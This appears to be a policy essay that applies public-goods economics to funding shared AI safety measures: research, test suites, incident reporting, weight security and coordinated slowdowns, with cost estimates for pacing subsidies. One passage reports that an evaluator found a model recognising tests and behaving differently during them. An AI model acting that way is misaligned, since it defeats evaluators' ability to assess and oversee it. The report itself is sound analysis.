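Fixed formulas help with both capture and crowding out. The fund could assign evaluators to developers at random and pay them a fee set in advance, so that evaluators could not win more work by being lenient. Contributors could also agree on their shares beforehand, as NATO members did for common facilities, so that a larger payment from the leader would require larger payments from everyone else. Someone would still have to revise the formulas as models changed, and the largest contributor would probably have the most influence over the revisions.

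Some objections apply to any single funder, however carefully it designs the scheme. It sets the original terms, and the others have to bargain with the only party that can pay. Its mistakes also affect everyone it supports. Coefficient funded AI safety when, in Berger's words, it "seemed a lot weirder", and he believes those early bets have turned out well. But if a sole donor had decided against funding AI safety, the field might have had little money when OpenAI needed outside investigators. Several funders would duplicate some work, but they would be less likely to all make the same mistake.

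Institutional design is least able to constrain a dominant funder when that funder is a state. A foundation can give its money away permanently, but a government cannot permanently give up its power to tax, regulate or restrict exports, and the next government may use that power differently. Giving both the United States and China seats on a common board might make the board more legitimate, but it would not give the board's inspectors access to Chinese models or give Washington a reason to accept the board's decisions.

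## Which safety measures one funder can supply alone

Most objections to a dominant funder concern its power over developers. A funder needs much less of that power if it can buy a safety measure outright. Whether it can do so depends on how developers' separate efforts combine to produce the result they share.

### Best-shot, additive and weakest-link goods

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways that efforts combine to produce a public good. In an additive good the sum of all efforts counts, as most theory about public goods assumes. The earlier example with four developers is additive, because each developer that joins adds 4 units to everyone's benefit. In a best-shot good only the largest effort counts, and in a weakest-link good only the smallest. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, treats the last two as extremes. In a "weaker-link" good, for instance,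 the smallest effort matters most but the others still help.

In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett (2007) used these distinctions to explain why countries supply some global public goods and not others. One capable country could protect everyone by building a system to deflect an asteroid. Slowing climate change requires many countries to act, but not very small ones such as Monaco. Eradicating polio requires every country to act, because the disease can spread again from the last place that has it. Anomaly (2009), in a review of the book, adds that even asteroid defence may be underfunded, since each country able to pay would rather another did.

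Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that free riding would be worst for best-shot goods and mildest for weakest-link goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed it. People free ride on best-shot goods largely because a second effort would be wasted. For the same reason, one payer is enough, so the finding does not count against relying on one.

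### Buying a project or insuring against failure

Suppose the four developers need only one project, which costs 10 units and is worth 4 to each of them. No developer will pay 10 to receive 4, but a funder that values the result at more than 10 can buy it. The funder could spend only 6.1 by subsidising one developer to do the project. That developer would gain just 0.1 while the others gained 4 each, so all four would prefer the funder to choose someone else.

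The developers could also fund the project themselves. If all four split the cost, each pays 2.5 for a benefit of 4. If one refuses, the other three pay about 3.3 each and still gain. If two refuse, the project fails, because the remaining two would each have to pay 5, which is more than the benefit. In an earlier paper for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett expected countries to supply goods like this if they could coordinate their contributions. One of his examples was CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which its member states fund jointly because probably none of them would have gained from building it alone.

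Now suppose joining still costs 10, but each developer receives 16 if all four join and nothing otherwise. In the last column of the table, the funder promises to pay 10 to any developer that joins if another stays out.

| Number of other developers that join | Payoff from joining | Payoff from holding out | Payoff from joining, with guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

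No developer can free ride, because the benefit disappears if any one of them stays out. But all four may still stay out because each fears that another will. Without the guarantee, a developer should join only if it is at least 62.5% sure that the other three will all join. If their decisions are independent, it has to be about 85% sure of each one. With ten developers and the same payoffs, that figure rises to about 95%.

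With the guarantee, a developer cannot lose by joining. A promise of 10.1 would make joining strictly better in both rows, and the funder would pay nothing if all four joined. The same promise would not work in the original example, where holding out always pays better.

The funder must still be able to pay the roughly 30 it would owe three developers if they joined and the fourth did not. The guarantee also cannot help a developer that lacks the first 10, or persuade one that would gain more than 6 on its competitors by holding out. And the funder may not know what joining costs each developer. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg studied weakest-link goods whose contributors know only their own costs. They found that several outcomes are possible and that even the best is inefficient.

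Experiments with people also suggest that a large joint gain may not be enough. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) describes a game in which ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10 and earn twice the group's lowest effort minus their own. Each would earn 10 if they all chose 10, but groups of people usually settle at an average effort of about 3 or 4 within ten rounds. Harrison and Hirshleifer's players moved in turn, which may help explain why they did better. A funder might therefore do well to sign up developers one at a time and in public.

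Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link good, and it nearly failed. According to Barrett's paper for the Task Force, the last country with the disease had a strong reason to eliminate it, because everyone could then stop vaccinating, but some poor countries could not afford to do so without help. Outside assistance came to about $98 million over roughly ten years, while the United States alone stood to save about $150 million a year. The United States would have gained even if it had paid the whole outside bill, yet voluntary contributions only trickled in. A rich actor may therefore not pay even when it would gain by doing so. Barrett thought that governments had not understood how much they stood to gain. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, Barrett (2007) concluded that success was not inevitable, although the theory suggests that free riding should not have been a problem.

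### Five safety measures

**Published alignment research** is the closest of the five to a best-shot good. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to check what a model is trying to do, no other laboratory has to rediscover it. Blomquist and colleagues class breakthroughs in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification) as best-shot goods. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a single AI Safety Project modelled on CERN, with its own computing power and many of the world's leading experts. But the project would also need the leading developers to agree to give it access to their models.

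Nobody knows in advance which research project will succeed, so a funder should back several. If each has an independent 30% chance, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is about 66%. Many advances also build on a long series of smaller results, so the research is partly additive. A single funder can still pay for several projects.

The class changes if researchers publish a method but developers do not adopt it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, observes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It argues that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them. Suppose a funder buys the research for 10, and adopting the method has the same costs and benefits as joining in the original example. The funder must then spend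 another 24.4 on subsidies, for a total of 34.4. If it values the result at 30, it would do better not to buy the research.

Writing **test suites** is a best-shot good, because every developer can use the same good one. Running them is different, since testing three models provides no information about a fourth. Blomquist and colleagues therefore treat common assessment standards as additive goods that need broad participation. They also warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move their work to places with looser rules.

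Tests also become less useful over time, as developers learn to game them or their models all score very highly. Some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. The 2026 Singapore Consensus reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found this so often in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it could not treat its results as reliable evidence of alignment.

A common test also becomes more valuable as more developers use it, which can keep a bad test in use. Barrett gives the QWERTY keyboard as an example of a standard that may have lasted too long. If a dominant funder chooses a bad test, developers may be stuck with it.

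**Incident reporting** is mostly additive. If four developers each see a quarter of all incidents, reports from three of them cover three quarters, a useful share. However, one hidden incident may matter more than all the rest, so for the most serious incidents, reporting is closer to a weakest-link good. Barrett recalls that Chinese authorities concealed the SARS outbreak, so other countries could not prepare, and the disease spread around the world within weeks.

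One funder can pay for a database of incident reports and for people to analyse them, but only the developers can supply the reports. A guarantee is also hard to design for incident reporting, because a developer that hides an incident probably worries more about lawsuits and lost customers than about the cost of writing a report.

**Protection of model weights** looks like a weakest-link good, because a thief can choose the least secure of several similar models. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Suppose four developers each face an independent 10% chance of theft in a given year. The chance that at least one loses its weights is then about 34%. If three of them cut their own risk to 1%, that chance falls to about 13%, so their efforts help even if the fourth does nothing. But if the thief turns to the fourth developer instead,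 the other three have protected only themselves. In both cases, the funder should spend its next dollar on the fourth.

This reasoning applies only to developers that want to keep their weights secret. Developers of open-weight models publish theirs, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus puts these models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier on common benchmarks. Protecting a closed model may therefore only delay the spread of its capabilities. A guarantee would not change an open-weight developer's decision to publish, because that decision does not come from fear that others will fail to protect their weights.

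**A slower pace** is the hardest to classify. If the danger depends on the total amount of frontier development, restraint is additive, so every developer that slows down helps. If it depends on the most advanced AI system, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, one developer that keeps racing can undo the restraint of all the others. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* has a separate chapter, headed "Mutual restraint", on agreements about what states ought not to do.

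Suppose four developers would each reach a dangerous capability in 12 months. If three of them agree to take 24, the fourth still reaches it in month 12. But if one developer would reach it in month 12 and the others in month 18, the leader can supply up to six months of extra time by itself, because that is the length of its lead.

Restraint by some can also lead others to do more of the harmful activity. Barrett points out that when some countries cut pollution, industry may move to countries that then pollute more. Customers and researchers might likewise leave a developer that slows down for one that does not. A funder therefore cannot pay for a slower pace as a single project. A guarantee would work only for developers that had nothing to gain by racing while the others waited.

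### What members can withhold

A funder that cannot supply a measure alone may still be able to reserve part of it for those who contribute.

| Measure | What members can withhold | What outsiders gain anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Published alignment research | Early access and help with using it | The published method |
| Test suites | Secret test questions, testers' time and detailed results | Fewer accidents with the tested models |
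| Incident reporting | Technical details and early warnings | Fewer repeated accidents among members |
| Protection of model weights | Security tools and information about threats | Fewer stolen models in circulation |
| Slower pace | Almost nothing | The extra time |

Secret test questions are probably the best thing to withhold, because secrecy also makes the test harder to game. A developer might join to have its model tested properly, especially if customers or insurers asked for the results. Early access to research is a weaker incentive, since it lasts only until publication.

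Withholding threat information may do more harm than good. If members learn of a new way to steal model weights and warn only each other, hackers can still use it on an outsider, and the members then face the stolen model too. Excluding an outsider from a weakest-link good can make members lose most of the benefit, whereas with an additive good they lose only what the outsider would have contributed. A sensible funder would send urgent warnings to everyone and reserve benefits such as security staff and routine analysis for members.

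Blomquist and colleagues suggest using trusted intermediaries to share general safety methods while withholding sensitive details. This would help rivals that cannot show each other everything, but the intermediary would have to satisfy both sides.

### Research that rivals have reason to share

Rivals can share some safety research without losing much competitive advantage. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which followed a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, called these topics "areas of mutual interest". It compared them to aircraft safety, where Boeing and Airbus cooperate on information and standards while competing for sales. Its examples include methods for verifying what an AI system does, standards for managing risk, risk evaluations, and agreed risk thresholds, such as the point at which a model could give attackers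 substantial help with a cyberattack.

A company may win customers after a rival's AI accident, so the document's claim that no organisation or country benefits from AI incidents is a little too optimistic. The claim is more plausible for accidents serious enough to turn the public against AI in general.

A funder can support shared research of this kind fairly cheaply, because it need only pay for the research, not compensate anyone for falling behind. The 2026 edition defines areas of mutual interest more cautiously than the first, as research and information that developers can collaborate on at little risk. A company that risks little by sharing may also gain little, so it may not share unless somebody pays.

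The 2025 edition recorded agreement among people who contributed as individuals, so it did not commit their employers or governments. It also left out policy research, so it is more useful for choosing research projects than for deciding whether developers should slow down.

Some safety research is too sensitive to share freely. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons involve national security information that might leak. A government could pay for such a test and still be unwilling to share it with other countries. The 2025 Singapore Consensus recommends secure facilities where outsiders can examine a model thoroughly without being able to steal it, and a similar arrangement might protect the test.

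The 2026 edition also supports research on hardware that would let companies or states prove they were keeping a commitment without revealing proprietary information. One funder could pay to develop it. Developers might then be able to check each other's pace without letting inspectors into their laboratories, but each would still have to agree to install the hardware.

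## What participation would cost and who could pay

Running a common test takes a developer some time and money. A developer that slows down may also lose the race. In the four-developer example, a developer that holds out saves 6 units whatever the others do, and nobody gains or loses a lead. The example therefore greatly understates what a developer would give up by slowing down.

### The price of the last participant

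Suppose a developer that holds out alone also gains 20 by overtaking the other three, perhaps because it reaches a valuable capability first and takes their customers. If two or more hold out, they keep up with each other and nobody gains the 20.

| Number of other developers that join | Payoff from joining | Payoff from holding out | Payment that makes the two equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 | 6 |
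| 1 | −2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 32 | 26 |

If all four developers participate, any one that left would be the only hold-out, so the funder must pay each of them 26. This raises the total from 24 to 104. Each developer then ends with 32, as much as it would have had by beating the others. The funder in effect pays for the prize four times, although only one developer could have won it.

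The last developer to join must be paid more because the others' restraint lets it overtake them. A developer racing against three rivals may gain nothing on them, but the same effort puts it ahead once they slow down. The payment jumps suddenly from 6 to 26 only because a developer must be the lone hold-out to win the prize. If all the hold-outs had equal chances of winning it, the payment would rise from 11 for the first developer to join to 12.7 for the second, 16 for the third and 26 for the last.

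The funder might try to save money by signing binding contracts with three developers at 6 each and paying 26 only to the fourth, for a total of 44, but every developer would then want to be the fourth.

Inspection is a better way to reduce the funder's payments. Suppose that if the other developers discover a hold-out in time, they abandon the agreement and catch up, leaving the hold-out with nothing. With an even chance of discovery, holding out is worth 16 on average instead of 32, and the payment needed to keep each developer in falls from 26 to 10. This saves the funder 64 across the four developers, so it could spend up to that much on inspection without being worse off. A penalty of just over 26 for holding out would also keep everyone in, and nobody would have to pay it. The case for a funder that can impose penalties gets stronger as the prize gets larger.

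### What the funds hold and what they have paid

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, launched a pooled fund called the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). By February 2026, new contributors had brought the total to £27 million, or roughly $35 million. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The average is about £450,000 per project. At that average, funding the other 41 shortlisted projects would have cost about £18 million more, although some may not have merited funding.

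Part of the support comes in kind. DIGIT reported that the terms at launch included up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* names Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic as the suppliers of computing power. Such credits are useful to academics and probably cost the suppliers less than their face value.

The AI Safety Fund is older and smaller. The four founding members of the Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropists set it up in late 2023 with over $10 million. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 later recipients, which together received more than $5 million for projects such as monitoring AI agents for signs of scheming. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow research projects.

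The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has far more money on paper. At the end of 2025 it held OpenAI shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion, making it the largest American charity by assets, according to the New York Times report in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and gave away about $41 million that year. Of that, $40.5 million went to 208 community organisations, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

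The foundation's promises are much larger than its past grants. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience without giving a time frame, as WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

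Only a small part of this is for shared safety measures. The $1 billion covers life sciences, jobs, community programmes and AI resilience. Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the resilience programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants for biosecurity, cybersecurity, young people and the safety of AI models. An even split among the four would give model safety about $33 million, close to the size of the whole Alignment Project. In October the foundation announced $50 million for 163 community nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

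Coefficient Giving has the longest record of these funders. It has directed about $7 billion since 2014 and expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Roughly half of the 2026 money is a one-off increase for global health charities, and the rest has to cover other causes as well as AI.

| Funder | Pledged or planned | Awarded or paid | Part for AI safety |
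|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million by February 2026 | Over £27 million awarded | All |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million since 2023 | Over $5 million paid to 11 later recipients | All |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion with no time frame, including early spending from a one-year pledge of at least $1 billion | $1 billion approved and several hundred million paid by December 2026 | One of four areas in one of four programmes |
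| Coefficient Giving | $2 billion in 2026 | About $7 billion directed since 2014 | A minority of the 2026 money |
| Canadian and Australian government institutes | Contributions to the Alignment Project | Part of its £27 million | All |

Government institutes also provide technical expertise. The UK institute says it has recruited over 100 technical staff, and its researchers advise the projects it funds. That expertise may help a new test suite more than another grant would.

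Anthropic's public benefit fund may become a much larger source of money. It holds about 847 million shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). They would be worth about $63 billion at the $74 a share assumed in the prospectus. How much of this will go to AI safety is unknown. The fund is also a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic, so it lacks Coefficient's independence.

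### What a one-month delay would cost

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026 (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, 2026), or about $4.2 billion a month. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and $33 billion in the first nine months (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year*, 2026), so its third-quarter revenue was about $16.7 billion, or $5.6 billion a month.

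A delayed release does not stop a company from selling its existing models, so these figures greatly overstate the loss. OpenAI's autumn sales give a better estimate. They surged after it launched GPT-6 in September but then stalled, largely because of the weak reception of GPT-6.2. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* puts OpenAI's year-end target at around $62 billion in annualised revenue, about $12 billion above the November level.

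If a successful new model accounts for this $12 billion gap, a one-month delay would cost OpenAI about $1 billion in revenue. Attributing all of the gap to the model probably makes this estimate too high, as does assuming that the extra sales would begin on the day of release. Assuming that no customer leaves for good during the delay makes it too low. OpenAI would also lose less profit than revenue, because it would save the cost of serving the extra customers.

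If delay costs one company $1 billion a month, all of the Alignment Project's money would pay for about one day of it, and the OpenAI Foundation's pledge for the year would pay for a month. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI itself gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million, an amount the company takes in about every 80 minutes at its November rate.

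Anthropic's decision to delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks allows a second rough estimate. Its revenue in the second quarter was $11.56 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), so average monthly revenue rose by about $1.7 billion between the second and third quarters. If the next model would have added as much monthly revenue, and its release slips by the same six weeks, Anthropic gives up about $2.4 billion. It accepted the delay without compensation, which suggests a funder might not have to cover the full loss. But Anthropic chose the timing itself and might want more for a delay someone else chose.

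A funder would also have to agree with each company on how to measure revenue. In September, reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion, about $20 billion above the figure it later gave investors. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus* attributes the difference to investors trying to match Anthropic's method, which includes sales through cloud partners. If a subsidy depended on revenue, each company would have reason to prefer the method that gave the larger number.

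Losing ground to rivals could matter more than losing revenue. OpenAI's latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion. If a month's delay let a rival overtake it and lowered that value by 1%, its owners would lose $12.5 billion, over twelve times the lost revenue. The 1% is only an illustration, and lost ground may be easier to recover than this suggests. OpenAI spent much of 2026 trying to catch up with Anthropic in coding tools, yet one well-received model was enough to lift its sales sharply. Customers who switch that readily can also return to a developer they left. A lead in capabilities may last longer than a lead in sales, especially if the leader's models speed up its research.

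When all the developers delay together, they avoid much of the loss of position because nobody gets ahead. But each is still tempted to break the agreement, because keeping it means passing up a chance to win the prize of 20 in the example. A funder that reimbursed only lost revenue would not reduce that temptation.

Commitments to buy computing power make a long pause harder still. OpenAI has committed to spend around $750 billion by the end of the decade, and Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases come to $900.9 billion, about half of it due through 2030. Spread evenly over the four years from 2027, OpenAI's commitments would come to about $15.6 billion a month, nearly four times its current monthly revenue. The companies would owe this money with or without a pause, so it is not an extra cost of slowing down. But companies with commitments this large need their revenue to keep growing,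 and their investors and suppliers would resist anything that threatened that growth.

### What the existing funds can buy

Existing funds can comfortably pay for alignment research. A research group with little compute has no frontier revenue to give up, so even a £50,000 grant, the smallest the Alignment Project offered in 2025, may change what it does. The funds can also pay for test suites, incident databases and independent evaluators. Redwood's grant of about $36 million shows what one well-funded evaluator costs, and Coefficient or the OpenAI Foundation could afford several grants of that size.

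Joint testing becomes expensive only if it delays a release. If developers can run the tests while they prepare the launch, they pay mainly for staff and computing time. Delaying the launch for the full 30 days in Hassabis's proposal would cost a company like OpenAI about $1 billion. A funder would therefore save far more by making the tests faster than by negotiating lower fees for evaluators.

| Measure | Rough cost | Who could pay |
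|---|---|---|
| One alignment research project | £50,000 to £1 million | Any of the funds |
| One large independent evaluator | $36 million | A large foundation |
| One-month release delay at one developer | $1 billion in revenue | A very large foundation, once |
| One-month delay at four developers | $4 billion in revenue | A state, or a foundation that could sell a large holding of shares |
| One-year delay at four developers | $48 billion in revenue, plus any payment for position | A state |

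The last two rows treat all four developers as if they were OpenAI and assume that each delays only one important release. A one-year slowdown would probably delay several, so $48 billion is a low estimate. It is still only about 0.04% of the world's 2025 output of $118 trillion. A group of rich states could afford that, but their voters might not accept large payments to some of the world's most valuable companies for delaying releases.

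The OpenAI Foundation has enough wealth on paper to cover $4 billion a month for more than three years, but most of that wealth is its stake in OpenAI. It could not sell tens of billions of dollars' worth of shares quickly without pushing down the price. The foundation also controls OpenAI, so competitors such as Anthropic or Google would have good reason to distrust its offer to pay them to slow down, and antitrust officials might question the arrangement too.

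If the delay allows one developer to overtake the others, even a state may find compensation too expensive. Paying each of the four developers 1% of a $1.25 trillion valuation for its position would add $50 billion in the first month alone. A state could more cheaply order all its developers to wait. None of them could then legally overtake another, and the state would owe them compensation only if it chose to pay or its courts required it. The order would not bind developers abroad, so the state might still have to pay or threaten the last participant.

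### Whether the money would last

A developer that slows down cannot recover the lost months if the funder later stops paying, so it will ask for more if it doubts the promise. In the prize version of the example, if each developer sees a 20% chance that the payment never arrives, the funder must promise each one 32.5 instead of 26, or 130 for all four.

The UK's Alignment Project shows how quickly funding plans can change. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute said applications for the next round would open that summer, and its *Our priority research areas* still expected this in March. By August, its *The Alignment Project* said the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Existing projects kept their awards, so the change mainly hurt researchers who had planned to apply. A similar change would be much more serious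 for a developer in the middle of a two-year slowdown.

The institute is part of a government department, so its budget depends on ministers and their priorities. It changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in 2025 and launched the Alignment Project afterwards, so the change evidently did not end its interest in alignment. Still, a later government could keep the institute and drop the fund. A large American subsidy would face similar risks, since Congress would have to keep voting for the money.

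Private funders can change direction too. The OpenAI nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after it set up a for-profit company. Much of its research presumably moved into the company, so it abandoned its mission less than the fall suggests. But in 2024 it gave only $7.6 million in grants, including $1 million to the AI Safety Fund. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP that tax forms are a poor guide to whether the organisation serves its charitable purpose.

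Zaremba wrote that OpenAI's early team thought making AI benefit society depended mainly on solving technical alignment, whereas the foundation now sees alignment as one part of a larger problem. The broader view may well be right, but it means alignment research must compete for money with pandemic prevention and the protection of children.

Less than two years after the AI Safety Fund began, its first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over. This allowed the fund to continue, but it now depends more closely on the companies whose models its grantees study.

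Falling share prices threaten research grants less than they threaten payments for pacing. A 10% fall in the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake would erase about $16.7 billion, more than sixteen times its pledge for the year. Yet even after a 90% fall, the foundation could give $1 billion a year for sixteen years if it could find buyers for the shares. Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price soon after the company went public, then rose to 45% above it by early December. A fund can withstand swings like these if it spends only a small part of its assets each year.

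Pacing would require much more money, and it would probably reduce the value of the shares used to fund it. Investors value AI companies largely for their expected growth, and a slowdown is meant to reduce that growth for a time. If a fund held $60 billion in AI shares and an agreed slowdown cut their price by 30%, it would lose $18 billion before it had paid anyone. The fund could avoid this loss by selling the shares before it announced the plan, but investors might then accuse it of trading on inside information.

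Paying developers in advance would reassure them, but the funder could lose its money if they cheated. The two sides could instead place the full sum with an independent trustee, who would release it monthly after inspectors confirmed that each developer was keeping to the agreement. The funder would need all the money at the start, which for a one-year delay at four developers means at least $48 billion in cash or government bonds.

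## How subsidies and sanctions perform in models and experiments

In the four-developer example, a subsidy or a penalty of 6.1 makes every developer join the shared safety measure. This calculation ignores how the other developers react when one leaves an agreement. It also assumes that somebody is willing to pay for the incentive and that people choose the option with the highest payoff. Economists have mostly used models of environmental treaties to study who joins and who pays, and laboratory games to study how people behave.

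### Which coalitions hold together

A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Whether a member would gain by leaving depends on what the remaining members do next. *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements* (Finus, 2008) surveys the standard treaty model, in which countries first decide whether to sign. The members then choose the effort levels that are best for them jointly, while each outsider does what is best for itself. If a member leaves, the remaining members choose again based on what is best for the smaller group.

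Suppose there are four developers, and each one that joins the measure bears a cost of 10 units and gives all four a benefit of 4 units each. A coalition of three or four goes ahead, but a coalition of two does nothing because it would lose by acting.

| Members | Each member's payoff | Its payoff if it left | Each outsider's payoff | Its payoff if it joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
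| 3 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | – | – |

Only a group of three both achieves something and stays together. If one of the three leaves, the other two stop cooperating and the leaver loses its gain of 2. If one of four leaves, the other three keep cooperating, so the leaver doubles its payoff.

With ten developers and the same costs and benefits, the stable coalition would still have three members. It would secure 90 of a possible 300 units, compared with 18 of a possible 24 with four developers. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two models, one with repeated dealings, to study treaties that no outside party can enforce. In both, agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource.

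Larger coalitions can be stable when there is less to gain. If each joiner gave everyone only 2.6 units, and one of four developers left, the remaining three would lose 2.2 units each by continuing, so they would stop. All four would therefore stay in, but each would gain only 0.4 units. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calls the tendency of voluntary climate coalitions to be either small or shallow the "small coalition paradox".

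The paradox is less troubling for frontier developers than for the world's governments, because three out of four is a respectable turnout. It may also be less general than it looks. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, note that economists reached their consensus on small coalitions from examples with particular formulas for costs and benefits. And when experimenters closely copied the assumptions of a linear version of Barrett's model, they found very little support for two of its odder predictions. One was that the number of cooperators does not depend on the size of the group. The other was that a higher cost of contributing brings more cooperation. (In the example, raising the cost from 10 to 14 would make a coalition of four stable, because three could no longer gain without the fourth.)

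Most of these models also assume that signatories comply and that each country acts as a single decision-maker. Many allow only one treaty. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, report that when countries can sign rival agreements, they usually form several coalitions and never one that includes every country. An American-led and a Chinese-led bloc would fit that pattern, though the result comes from models of identical countries.

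### Paying the last one to join

The three members of the stable coalition could pay the fourth developer to join without using outside money. If it joined, each member would gain 4, or 12 in all, and it would be 6 worse off before any payment. If each member pays it 2.1, the fourth developer ends with 12.3 instead of 12, and each member ends with 3.9 instead of 2.

*Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993) shows that self-financed transfers like this can enlarge a coalition, and may even bring in every country, but only with some form of commitment. In the example, once the fourth developer has joined, any of the payers could collect 12 instead of 3.9 by leaving and letting the other three carry on, so the payers have to commit to staying.

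Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, objects that this result follows almost trivially from its assumption, because countries that cooperate whatever their incentives can pay others to cooperate too. Commitment also conflicts with the idea of a self-enforcing treaty, as Carraro and Siniscalco themselves acknowledged.

The objection is weaker when the funder is not a developer. A foundation can't skip tests or rejoin the race, so it only has to commit to keep paying. A government with its own frontier developers is closer to the three payers, since it may be tempted to withdraw its companies from the agreement once foreign ones have agreed to slow down.

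Transfers can also break up a coalition, because its members may fight over how to divide them. Nordhaus imagines three regions that together gain 300 from an agreement and decide by majority vote how to split it. They might start with 100 each, but two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave 80 for the third. The third can then offer one of those two a better deal, and the bargaining can continue indefinitely. A funder that pays every developer the same published rate avoids much of this problem, because there is no fixed sum to divide.

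Another way to enlarge a coalition is to tie the public good to a club good. Carraro and Siniscalco give the example of an environmental treaty whose members also share technology. For AI, the shared technology might be a computing cluster. But members get less of an advantage from a shared technology as more of their competitors acquire it. Carraro and Siniscalco show that members may then prefer to keep out some countries that want to join, which is a poor outcome if the goal is for everyone to cooperate.

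### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus first models how much countries would cut carbon emissions if each considered only its own interests. In a simple version where countries differ only in size, average effort as a fraction of the efficient level equals the sum of the squares of their shares of the world economy. Ten equal countries would make 10% of the efficient effort. With actual national incomes, the figure is about 12%.

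The same formula gives some support to the case for a dominant funder. Four equal developers would make 25% of the efficient effort. If one had 70% of the industry and the other three had 10% each, the figure would rise to 52%, almost entirely because the largest would do more in its own interest. Nearly half the efficient effort would still go undone, and the result applies only to measures that a developer can do more or less of, such as safety research.

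Nordhaus proposes a club of countries that keep a minimum price on carbon and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus calls the tariff an external penalty because it works through trade rather than the climate. Members of an ordinary climate treaty can punish a defector only by emitting more themselves, which hurts them too.

Nordhaus tested the club in a model that divides the world into 15 regions, with four carbon prices and tariffs from 0% to 10%. The figures for the United States, which show how the incentive works, assume a carbon price of $25 a ton and that the other high-income countries have already joined.

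| Billions of dollars a year | United States joins | United States stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

The tariff makes joining the club $52.3 billion more attractive to the United States, mainly because members earn money from tariffs on countries that stay outside. Those earnings account for $36.7 billion, and the other $15.6 billion is the harm the United States avoids by not being outside itself.

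That profit disappears once everyone has joined, and then only the penalty keeps members from leaving. With a 2% tariff, the United States would lose about $10 billion a year in trade if it left a club that included all the other regions. It would save about $8.2 billion in climate costs, so it would be slightly better off staying.

No region joins the club unless non-members face a tariff. At a carbon price of $25, six of the 15 regions stay out with a 1% tariff, but all of them join at 2% or more. At $50, two regions stay out even with a 6% tariff, but the club gains $228 billion a year and loses only $0.7 billion through disrupted trade. At $100, some regions stay out even with a 10% tariff. With mid-range tariffs, the world's average carbon price is lower when the club requires a price of $100 than when it requires $50, because so many countries would rather pay the tariff than join.

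This happens because the cost of joining rises steeply with what the club demands, while the cost of the tariff stays the same. AI developers would face the same problem. For example, the prize for a lone hold-out raised the necessary penalty from 6 to 26. A club that began with joint testing and later added pacing, without raising its penalties, might therefore lose members that had been willing to test.

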